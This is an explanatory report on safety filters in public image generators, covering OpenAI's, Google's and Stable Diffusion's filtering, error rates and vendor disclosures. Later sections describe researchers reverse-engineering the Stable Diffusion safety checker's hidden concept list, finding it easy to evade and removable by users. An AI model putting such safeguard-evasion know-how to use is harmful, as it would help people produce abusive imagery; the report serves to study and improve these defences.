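# The deployed track record of safety filters on public image generators

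## How image generators work and where filters act

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description (the prompt) and, in newer versions, from pictures that the user uploads. These programs reached the public in 2022, when OpenAI let selected users try DALL·E 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators alone, according to a company figure reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). Some users ask for sexual pictures of real people, sexualised pictures of children, gore or forged news photographs. Vendors try to stop these with filters, a loose term for anything that keeps a system from making or showing a violating image (one that breaks the vendor's stated policy).

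How much a filter can do depends heavily on where the generator runs. A hosted system runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor controls every filter. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers learned in training), and the user decides which filters run.

### From prompt to picture

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models, which Shirvani (2026) describes in *Image Generation Models* as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. To train one, the developer adds random noise to a captioned picture and has a neural network predict the noise. Training reduces the average of |ε − ε̂|², where ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction. A network that predicts the noise well can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

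Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) developed latent diffusion, the method Stable Diffusion is based on, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. At every step, cross-attention feeds these numbers into the network, so the prompt influences which noise it removes. The network works on a compressed copy of the picture. If the compression shrinks each side eightfold, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid, which saves a lot of computation when the network has to run dozens or hundreds of times. At the end, a decoder turns the grid into pixels in a single pass.

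Because the process begins with random noise, one prompt can produce many different pictures. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) measured this using prompts written to produce unsafe images, each run from ten random starts. About 54% of the pictures were unsafe, but about 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. A filter that checks only the prompt runs before the picture exists, so it can only partly predict whether the picture will be unsafe.

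Chat assistants brought in a second method, autoregressive generation. A tokenizer turns a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, much as language models split up text, and a single network predicts each token from all the text and image tokens before it. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) uses the same training objective as language models, a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next token. OpenAI moved to this method in March 2025 with GPT-4o's image generator, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes hybrid models, including some that run diffusion inside the same network that handles the text and others in which a language model passes its internal representation of the request to a separate diffusion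 model. Google also builds image generation on its chat models; Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) is based on the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash.

Moving image generation into chat models helps filtering because the chat model can refuse a request before any picture exists. But the chat model can also edit uploaded photographs and write legible text into a picture, and OpenAI listed both among the new risks of the 2025 generator.

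### CLIP and cosine similarity

Several of the filters use CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained one network to turn pictures into embeddings and the other to do the same for text, using 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. In each round, they adjusted both networks on a batch of N pairs to make the embeddings similar for the N true pairs and dissimilar for the N² − N false pairings. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion false pairings per round. Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network as its prompt encoder, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) notes.

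"Similar" here means cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

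Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a beach photograph has the embedding (3, 4), the caption "people at the seaside" has (4, 3), and the caption "a tax form" has (4, −3). Each has length 5. The photograph and the seaside caption score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96. The photograph and the tax form score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0.

To build a filter, a developer stores the embedding of an unwanted concept and blocks every picture that scores above a threshold. The formula doesn't determine the right threshold, so the developer has to choose one. If the stored concept is "nudity", with the embedding (0, 5), the beach photograph scores (3×0 + 4×5) / 25 = 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 blocks it, though nobody in it is naked, while 0.85 lets it through, perhaps along with some pictures that do show nudity.

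The safety checker, the output filter distributed with Stable Diffusion, applies this rule to a fixed list of concepts. OpenAI used CLIP less directly for DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a small second model to turn the encoder's embeddings into a score for nudity and sexual content.

### Five places where a filter can act

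A teacher's request for a picture of a wounded soldier for a history poster is a borderline case. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, generally allowed violence in artistic and creative contexts but aimed to prevent photorealistic gore in certain others.

Training-data filtering removes unwanted images before training so that the model learns less about them. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes removing unsafe and violent images and filtering captions as well. Removing an image for one reason also prevents the model from learning from everything else in it. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI replaced its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery with narrower ones, partly because women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images that the filters removed, which had biased the model against depicting women.

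A prompt filter is any check on the user's text or uploaded image before a picture is made. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which refuses requests containing listed words or names. A classifier gives a graded answer instead. A blocklist that includes "wounded" would stop the teacher's request, but a classifier given the whole sentence might let it through. The free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories. Only six of these cover images; hate and harassment are among the text-only categories. A chat model can also refuse the request or rewrite it. In 2023, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts before passing the prompts to DALL·E 3.

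The generator itself can also act as a filter. Concept erasure means changing a trained model, or how it is sampled, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Black Forest Labs, the company behind the open-weight FLUX models, describes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) several rounds of extra training to suppress the concepts behind sexual images of children and of people who never consented. Similar training to suppress wounds might produce a model that draws a healthy soldier when the teacher asks for a wounded one. DALL·E 3 used a milder method that left the model unchanged. When a classifier detected a racy picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the noise removal away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

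Once the picture exists, an output filter checks it before the user sees it. Here the filter no longer has to guess what the random start will produce. It can still miss things, and OpenAI found in 2023 that its classifier struggled with pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The newer kind of output filter is a reasoning monitor, a multimodal model trained to judge prompts and pictures against a written policy. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which dates from September 2026, one such monitor checks the text, the uploaded images and the finished picture. (OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.)

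The last place a vendor can act is the account, by reviewing a user's requests over time and suspending the user. OpenAI bans accounts that upload known child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. A ban does nothing about the picture that led to it, but it stops the user from making more.

Only some of these safeguards are built into the weights that users download. Training-data filtering and concept erasure are part of every copy, although a user with some skill can train the model further and may weaken them. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to such retraining. Prompt and output filters are separate programs that can ship in the same package but run only if the user runs them. The licence described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*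 model card requires filters or manual review, and the company may check at random on deployers it knows about, but it cannot check on the others. Account suspension is not available, since running a model on one's own computer takes no account. The developer also cannot correct a mistake later, because nobody can recall all the copies.

Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. The European Open Source AI Index found downloadable weights for FLUX.2 but no list of data sources and no training code, so outsiders can't easily check what the developer filtered out of the training data.

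### Two errors and one table

A filter can fail by letting a violating image through (a missed harm) or by refusing a request that the policy allows (over-blocking). Recall is the share of violating images or requests that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of allowed ones that it blocks. In one test in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the filters caught 658 of the 685 violating images that an automated grader found, a recall of 96.1%.

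How often a block is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are bad. The table shows how a filter with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would handle 1,000 requests, first in a test where half are bad and then in traffic where 2% are. Both shares are invented for the example.

| | Test set, 50% bad | Traffic, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 500 | 20 |
| Caught | 450 | 18 |
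| Missed | 50 | 2 |
| Allowed requests | 500 | 980 |
| Wrongly blocked | 50 | 98 |
| All blocks | 500 | 116 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 90% | 16% |

Both columns describe the same filter. In the test, nine in ten of its blocks are correct, but in traffic about five in six affect someone who did nothing wrong. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the traffic column would have about 10 wrongful blocks and 18 correct ones.

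The rates in the table are close to real ones. OpenAI's final racy-image classifier for DALL·E 3 caught 88.1% of racy images on one of the company's test sets in 2023, with a false-positive rate of 10.4%. The base-rate effect also appeared in practice. About a month into the DALL·E 2 preview in 2022, OpenAI reported that its system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed only about 30% of those flags.

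Moving a filter's threshold trades missed images against wrongful blocks, and vendors deliberately choose which error to favour. OpenAI tuned its 2025 classifier for photographs of children to label doubtful cases as "child". The classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children in the test, but roughly one in five of its "child" labels was wrong. A better classifier can reduce one error with little increase in the other. The first version of the DALL·E 3 classifier caught 88.9% of racy images at a false-positive rate of 22.3%. Later work, much of it cleaning up mislabelled training pictures, more than halved the wrongful blocks and lowered recall by less than one percentage point.

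### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendor documents are the only public source for much of what happens inside a hosted system. They show which filters a company says it runs, but they are selective. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says that an engineer choosing a tool to detect child abuse imagery usually cannot find out which approach a vendor uses, let alone how often it misses such imagery.

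When a filter's code is public, outsiders can check the vendor's claims about it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the safety checker's rule from its source code and found harmless images that it blocked. Inspecting the code shows what a filter does when it runs, but not how many people have switched it off.

Most of the precise numbers come from vendors' own tests. These usually rely on hostile prompts, which are written to draw out a violating image. OpenAI warns that its results do not represent ordinary traffic and that its automated labels may contain errors. A test made up only of hostile prompts also cannot measure over-blocking, the blocking of allowed requests, because it includes no such requests. Outside benchmarks can include harmless requests and run the same prompts on several companies' systems. But outside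 testers receive only a picture or a refusal, often with no sign of which filter acted, and the vendor may change the filters soon after the test.

Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can erase a concept from an open-weight model and compare its pictures before and after with everything else held fixed. But many of the methods tested this way may never have shipped in a product.

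Counts of real output come closest to measuring harm because they cover what users obtained after every filter had run. They cannot be used to calculate recall, because they leave out the requests that the filters stopped. OpenAI's 2022 figures, by contrast, are based on reviewers' verdicts on flagged images. They show how often a flag was right but leave out the violating images that no one flagged.

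Case reports are often the earliest sign of a problem with a filter, but they are the weakest evidence of its frequency. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the safety filter on Google's image generator had begun to block entire categories of clothing, making the tool useless for fashion work. One such post is reason to look for over-blocking of clothing pictures, but measuring how common it is requires a benchmark or the vendor's logs.

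## What vendors have disclosed about filters on hosted services

Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI's documents moved from describing filters on training data to describing models that check a whole request against a written policy. The early documents explain in detail how the company built its filters, while the later ones contain more test results but less about how the filters work. Google publishes detailed instructions for developers but very little on how well its filters perform.

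### DALL·E 2: removing images before training

In a 2022 post, OpenAI described how it trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sex in DALL·E 2's training data, so that the model would learn as little as possible about either. OpenAI had collected hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, too many for people to check. For each category, staff wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the images that people label next.

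OpenAI chose those images in two ways. To reduce false positives, it set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the bad images, along with many harmless ones, and had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, which gave the classifier many examples of what not to flag. To find bad images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to overlook. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images and had people label those too.

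For the final pass, OpenAI set the thresholds to remove as much bad material as possible, even if that meant losing a lot of harmless material. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and by OpenAI's account most of the removed images did not violate its policy.

To check the effect of filtering training data, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, a predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but OpenAI didn't publish how much less.

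The comparison also revealed a side effect of filtering. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected two causes. The internet may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. To measure the problem across the whole dataset, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. Filtering had reduced the frequency of captions with "woman" by 14% and captions with "man" by 6%.

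### Correcting the bias with weights

OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had removed most heavily. In its example, a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs from a dataset with 100 images of each. A model trained on the remaining 50 cats and 25 dogs would probably draw cats twice as often as dogs. Counting the training error on every dog image twice restores the balance.

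In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which kinds of images need the extra weight. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to look at an image and estimate whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers from each. The estimate gives the image's weight:

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Because the classifier receives equal numbers of images from both datasets, this ratio measures how much more common that kind of image is in the unfiltered data than in the filtered data. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so a dog picture gets a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 2/3 of the filtered data, so a cat picture gets a weight of 0.75. A dog picture again counts twice as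 much as a cat picture, this time without anyone having to give the system information about dogs.

The classifier must not be too accurate. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every image in the filtered dataset the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter, and the weighting would correct nothing. OpenAI used a small CLIP model with a simple linear classifier on top, which could recognise broad kinds of images without predicting the filter's decision on each one.

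Applying the weights shrank the 14% drop for "woman" to about 1% and turned the 6% drop for "man" into a rise of about 1%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*. OpenAI's own post swaps the two words in this passage, apparently by mistake. OpenAI also trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the weights, and its pictures on the biased examples came much closer to the unfiltered model's.

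At most, the weights can restore the balance of the unfiltered model, which already drew mostly men as chief executives. They cannot bring back the pictures of women that the filters removed. The model instead learns more from the remaining pictures of women, which may correct the proportions without restoring the variety.

OpenAI also filtered near-duplicate images out of the training data, because its earlier models sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised questions of copyright and privacy. When staff generated pictures from 50,000 training captions, they found a few hundred such copies, all of images that had many near-duplicates in the dataset. Comparing every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and compared only those within the same cluster. This found 85% of the duplicate pairs in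 a test sample, and repeating the search with five different clusterings found 97%.

Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter, about five times as much as the filters for sex and violence had removed. Human evaluators still slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset, and a repeat of the 50,000-caption test found no copied training images. The filters for sex and violence did more visible damage because they disproportionately removed pictures of women.

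### DALL·E 3: a looser data filter and more checks around the model

In 2023, OpenAI loosened the training-data filter for DALL·E 3, which gave it more images to train on and reduced the bias against depicting women. The narrower filters targeted material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI did not disclose in the model's system card what share of the data it removed this time. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, so the filters around the model had more to catch.

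Users reached DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 wrote the prompts for it. ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite the prompt. A text classifier checked the conversation for violations, and blocklists covered several categories, including the names of living artists. OpenAI compiled the blocklists from its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users. Classifiers also checked the finished image. Outside testers who used both ChatGPT and the API encountered somewhat different filters on each, so a result from one did not necessarily hold for the other.

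Rewriting a prompt is less restrictive than refusing it, since the user still gets a picture. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT replaced the name of a famous basketball player with "a professional basketball player" and left the rest of the scene unchanged. It also described branded objects in generic terms and specified varied kinds of people where the user had been vague. This last change sometimes went wrong, as when ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens in a scene about tiny potato kings.

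OpenAI tested several versions of this rewriting against its own guidelines for depicting people. ChatGPT's original instructions scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Passing the prompt through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI nevertheless launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience.

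OpenAI's handling of public figures shows most clearly how different checks covered different cases. Its policy at the time was to prevent images of public figures, but an early trial of more than 100,000 requests produced about 3,500 images that contained one. Some of these images came from requests that did not name the person, so a blocklist of names could not have stopped them. OpenAI extended the blocklist, had ChatGPT refuse more requests, and added an output filter for famous faces.

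It then ran 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output filter, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. The test did not measure how many of the refused requests would have led to a harmless picture.

Testers also found that harmless words could produce images that the policy banned. OpenAI took this as evidence that checking the prompt was not enough.

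### Teaching a classifier to notice small areas

The hard part of building DALL·E 3's CLIP-based output filter for sexual images was getting accurately labelled training images. OpenAI first labelled each image by running its prompt through a text moderation tool, assuming that an unsafe prompt produces an unsafe image. Unsafe prompts often produced safe images, so the classifier learned from mislabelled examples.

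OpenAI then used a Microsoft image-analysis service that scored each picture on how likely it was to be racy. The service also labelled each picture as racy or not, but OpenAI found those labels unreliable for its purposes. It had people check 1,024 pictures to choose a cutoff score, then relabelled the dataset using that cutoff.

Pictures with only a small offensive area remained difficult to classify. A classifier trained mostly on pictures that are racy throughout is unlikely to learn to detect a small racy area. To make suitable training examples, OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and 100,000 racy ones, and filled a region covering 20% of each harmless picture with a racy one.

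On its own, this would have taught the classifier to look for pasted rectangles, because every picture with one was bad. OpenAI therefore made a second version of each picture with another harmless picture pasted into the same place, so that the classifier had to use the rectangle's contents to tell the two versions apart.

OpenAI also changed the classifier to score three crops of a finished picture, taken from one end to the other, and use the highest score. The classifier had previously scored a single crop from the centre, which cuts off the ends of a wide or tall picture.

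OpenAI tested each step on 64 difficult pictures, all racy and many with only a small offensive area. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Version of the classifier | Caught, out of 64 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1.6% |
| Original, with three crops | 2 | 3.1% |
| Better training settings, one crop | 7 | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 24 | 37.5% |
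| More cleaned data | 31 | 48.4% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures added | 41 | 64.1% |
| The same, with three crops | 50 | 78.1% |

Cleaner data accounted for 24 of the extra catches, more than the cut-and-paste pictures (10) and the final switch to three crops (9) combined. Without the earlier changes, the crops added only one catch, because the original classifier could rarely recognise a small offensive area even when a crop included it.

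The final result is imprecise because the set has only 64 pictures. If they were a random sample of such cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. The set also contains no harmless pictures, so it can't show whether the improvements caused more wrongful blocks. On a separate test, the false-positive rate was almost the same with the cut-and-paste pictures (10.4%) as without them (10.6%).

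The three crops did not change that rate, which is a little odd because taking the highest of three scores can only add blocks. Perhaps the test used square pictures, for which the three crops would be identical. If so, the 10.4% would not include any extra wrongful blocks on wide and tall pictures.

### GPT-4o: a filter that reads the policy

OpenAI's policy for GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, required finer judgements than detecting sexual images does. For example, it allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the picture did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. A filter that looks only for the symbol would treat a museum exhibition poster and an extremist recruitment poster alike. OpenAI had also stopped trying to block every picture of an adult public figure, so its filters had to judge how a picture showed the person.

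OpenAI introduced the reasoning monitor for judgements of this kind. In the 2025 design, the chat model could first refuse to start the image tool. If it started the tool, text and image classifiers could block the request before generation. The reasoning monitor and classifiers for child sexual abuse material then checked the finished picture. OpenAI mentioned the monitor only at this last stage.

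The new generator could edit photographs, so uploads needed their own checks. OpenAI compared every upload with known abuse images using Safer, a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn. This matching finds only images already identified and catalogued. OpenAI also used a Thorn classifier to look for new abuse material in both uploads and generated pictures.

Another classifier sorted uploads by whether they showed a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or no photorealistic person. OpenAI wanted pictures of an adult and a child together to be labeled "child". The label mattered because at launch the company did not allow any edits to photographs of children. A parent could not use the tool to change the background of a family photograph with a child in it, and an adult who looked young might be blocked too. OpenAI accepted these limits at first and planned to evaluate whether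 it could allow such edits safely.

### The 2026 systems: judging text and picture together

By April 2026, the monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.0 checked all the text and images going into the generator as well as the picture coming out, according to OpenAI. The company didn't say when it had expanded the monitor's role. Separate safety classifiers still examined each request before it reached the image system.

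Images 2.0 also had a thinking mode, which could search the web and plan a picture before making it. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a hostile request into a safe picture. Prompt rewriting in 2023 had a similar aim, but in thinking mode the generating system itself was trained to make the change, so fewer violating images reached the later filters.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI replaced the first round of classifiers with policy checks by a language model. It also listed a new layer that analyzes the prompt and uploaded images together, meant to catch malicious edits. OpenAI described the April version of the monitor as reasoning about content policies, and the September version as also reasoning about the intent behind a prompt.

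A shop's catalogue shows why the combination matters. Suppose the policy bars sexualised edits of real people without their consent, and a filter has to handle two instructions and two uploads:

| | Photograph of a shop mannequin | Photograph of a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Change the background | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the clothes to lingerie | Allowed | Violation |

Only the combination of the lingerie instruction and the colleague's photograph breaks the policy; the other three are allowed. A filter that reads only the text must either block that instruction for both the mannequin and the colleague or allow it for both. A filter that checks only the photograph must block all edits of the colleague or none. Running the two filters separately doesn't help, because neither has enough information to identify the bad combination. A model that receives the text and photograph together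 has that information, but those inputs still don't show whether the colleague agreed.

If one monitor checks both the request before generation and the picture afterward, and it misapplies part of the policy, it may make the same mistake in both checks. Separate classifiers can also have blind spots, but they are less likely to share all of them. OpenAI still runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, and it uses the monitor to apply a dedicated biological-safety policy.

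OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it built the monitor than about how it built the DALL·E 3 classifier. For the classifier, it reported each change to the training data and the effect on error rates. The 2026 cards give no comparable account of the monitor's training data or of how much each improvement helped. They also omit how often the system refuses requests that the policy allows, a figure OpenAI published for the 2025 system.

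OpenAI also discloses less about its training data than it used to. For Images 2.5, it says it reduces personal information in the data and uses safety classifiers to keep out harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. It doesn't give the share of images removed or repeat the caption counts it published in 2022, so outsiders can't tell whether its filters still remove more pictures of women than of men.

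Vendors have a reasonable case for keeping some of this private, since detailed policy instructions or thresholds could help people get around the monitor. The case is much weaker for withholding an overall rate of wrongful refusals, because publishing it would help users and researchers and give attackers very little useful information.

### What Google tells developers

Google's most specific public information is in its developer documentation. Google Cloud describes three ways a request for a Gemini image can fail on Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications. The model may refuse, usually with a written explanation, or a safety filter may block either the prompt or the response. Each type of failure returns a different signal to the developer's program.

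Google also publishes numeric codes for the filter categories. Most categories have separate codes for prompts and pictures, but some apply at only one stage:

| What the filter checks | Categories with a code |
|---|---|
| Prompts and pictures | Children, celebrities, hate, sexual content, violence, prohibited content, other safety issues |
| Prompts only | Dangerous content, personal information, toxic language, vulgar language |
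| Pictures only | People or faces, where the developer's settings exclude them |

The codes Google Cloud returns for blocked requests can help developers find wrongful blocks. If a publisher's request for a medieval battle scene fails, the code can show whether the violence filter blocked the wording or the finished picture, so the developer knows which check to examine. But Google Cloud does not include thresholds or error rates with the codes, and developers have no published figure for how often a given filter is wrong.

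Developers can adjust some of the filtering. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* states that developers using Imagen, Google's dedicated family of image models, can set how strictly the filters act, turn off the generation of people or faces, and request rounded scores for a list of safety attributes. According to documentation from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the filters check uploaded images as well as prompts and generated pictures, and an app may need Google's approval before it can generate people.

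Google's settings let developers decide part of the trade-off between missing harmful content and blocking harmless content. A children's drawing app might choose the strictest level and exclude faces, while a film studio might choose a looser level. Their error rates could be quite different even with the same Imagen model, so anyone testing Imagen's filters needs to record the settings.

### What Google's model cards leave out

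Google's model cards contain far more about picture quality than about safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), published in June, reports how evaluators rated the model against eight others on 13 kinds of task, including visual design and doodle-based editing, with a margin of error for every score. The card gives no results for harmful content such as sexual or hateful pictures. Its only safety finding is that Google DeepMind judged the model unlikely to reach any of the "Critical Capability Levels" for severe risks in its safety framework, because the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached them. The card names six kinds of mitigation, including dataset filtering, "conditional pre-training" and safety filtering in the product, but describes each in only a few words and refers readers to the underlying Gemini model's card for more. Google DeepMind used the same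 format in February for the larger Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana 2.

Parts of these safety sections seem to come from cards for text models. Their examples of harmful content include medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but not sexual images of real people made without their consent. Google prohibits such images, and Google Cloud names them explicitly in its rules for Vertex AI. The model card itself does not mention this or explain how Google tests for them.

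The cards explain who carries out the checks. Specialist teams try to make the models break the rules, evaluators outside the development team run their own tests, and Google reviews ethics and safety before release. These descriptions are evidence that a checking process exists, but they don't measure how well the filters work.

Google disclosed more for Imagen 4, reporting that the model performed similarly to or better than Imagen 3 in tests for violence, hate and sexualisation. A comparison with the previous model can reveal a decline, but it doesn't show how often either model fails. The two models could perform similarly even if each let through one violating image in ten.

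Google also has a newer image model than the two these Gemini cards describe. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported that Google's image-editing app began switching to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November. Google advertised more realistic images, cleaner text and more precise edits. Greater realism and better editing also make forged photographs more convincing, so Google would need to repeat content-safety tests on the new model even if it had published results for the older ones.

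## The Stable Diffusion safety checker and filtering in open-weight models

OpenAI and Google can correct a filter on their own servers as soon as they find a mistake. Stability AI gave up that control in August 2022, when it let anyone download Stable Diffusion. The model came with an output filter that runs on the user's computer, but users could leave it out. Later versions also relied on training-data filtering, and the first attempt at strict filtering made it harder to get good pictures of people.

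### How the safety checker decides

Stable Diffusion's developers added the safety checker three days before the public release, according to Rando and colleagues. It examines the finished picture, not the prompt. CLIP's image network turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the checker computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and 17 fixed vectors. Each vector is the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase for content the developers wanted to block, and each has its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the program replaces the picture with a black image.

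Three more vectors, which the code labels "special care", stand for children. If a picture matches one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds slightly rather than blocking the picture outright, so it is stricter with pictures that seem to include a child.

Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduced the code that makes the decision. Written as a formula, the score for concept k is

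s_k = cos(v, c_k) − t_k + a

where v is the picture's embedding, c_k is the concept's vector and t_k is its threshold. The adjustment a is normally 0 and becomes 0.01 once the picture matches a special-care vector. The program rounds each score to three decimal places and blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero.

Suppose the model draws a family at the beach, and the picture's similarity to the concept "nude" is 0.185. The threshold for that concept is 0.19. Suppose also that the picture is well below the other 16 thresholds. The result then depends on whether the picture also matches a special-care vector:

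- No match: 0.185 − 0.19 + 0 = −0.005, so the user sees the picture.
- Match: 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, so the user gets a black image.

The 17 thresholds all lie between 0.18 and 0.22. They are low because CLIP gives even a well-matched picture and phrase a similarity far below 1. Small changes matter in such a narrow range, and the special-care adjustment is a quarter of the gap between the lowest and highest thresholds. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment will also block more harmless pictures, but the comment includes no error rates for choosing a value.

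### What the hidden list contained

The developers published the 17 vectors without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues tried to recover the words by running lists of common English words, profanities and body parts through the same CLIP text network and looking for matching embeddings. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. After publishing, they learned that the list of words was already public in plain text in a repository belonging to LAION, the group that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data, though nothing in the repository indicated that the checker used it.

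All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex, so none covered violence or gore. In the researchers' trials, the checker let violent pictures through, including violent pictures of children. The special-care rule could not help, because it only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts. The checker also put no limits on realistic pictures of public figures, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time. An app developer who found a "safety checker" in the package could easily have assumed it covered much more than it did.

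Even for sexual content, Rando and colleagues found that the checker was easy to evade.

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When the researchers generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP had placed the pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work), an association it presumably learned from the web. With only 15 pictures, the true rate of wrongful blocks for that prompt could be from about 30% to 75%, but the difference between Trump and the others is probably too large to be due to chance.

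Boykis got a black image while trying to generate a picture of dolphins for a blog post, and could only guess at the reason. The safety checker records which concept an image matched, but it returns only a yes or no, with a general warning and a suggestion to try another prompt or random seed. Developers using Google's image generator, by contrast, get a code for the category that caused a block.

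*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of a method for steering the model away from inappropriate pictures, rejected the checker as a measuring tool because of its high false-positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and hiding doubtful pictures. The study's nudity test counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate, so some of the blocks it counted as false positives might be correct under a stricter policy.

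### Why the developers hid the list

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. But in a proposed edit to the model card, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert wrote that the purpose was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

Rando and colleagues accepted that sparing users explicit words was a valid aim, but thought secrecy did more harm than good. App developers who didn't know that the checker ignored violence had no reason to add a filter for it. The researchers also cited an old principle of computer security, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its parts secret, and warned that a hidden list could be used for censorship.

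The case for publishing the checker's list of blocked concepts is stronger than the case for keeping it secret. A single pass through lists of candidate words took about a minute on one graphics processor, so secrecy did little to stop anyone determined to learn what was blocked. It mostly kept the list from developers who took the checker on trust. Publishing the list on a separate page with a content warning would have spared other users the explicit words.

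### A filter that the user can leave out

Patrick Esser, one of Stable Diffusion's developers, merged the checker into the original image-generation script as a separate module loaded from the Diffusers library. The generator works without it. The checker runs after the finished picture is already on the user's computer, and whoever controls the program decides whether to run it. A hosted system can safely use the same sequence because the unchecked picture stays on the vendor's server.

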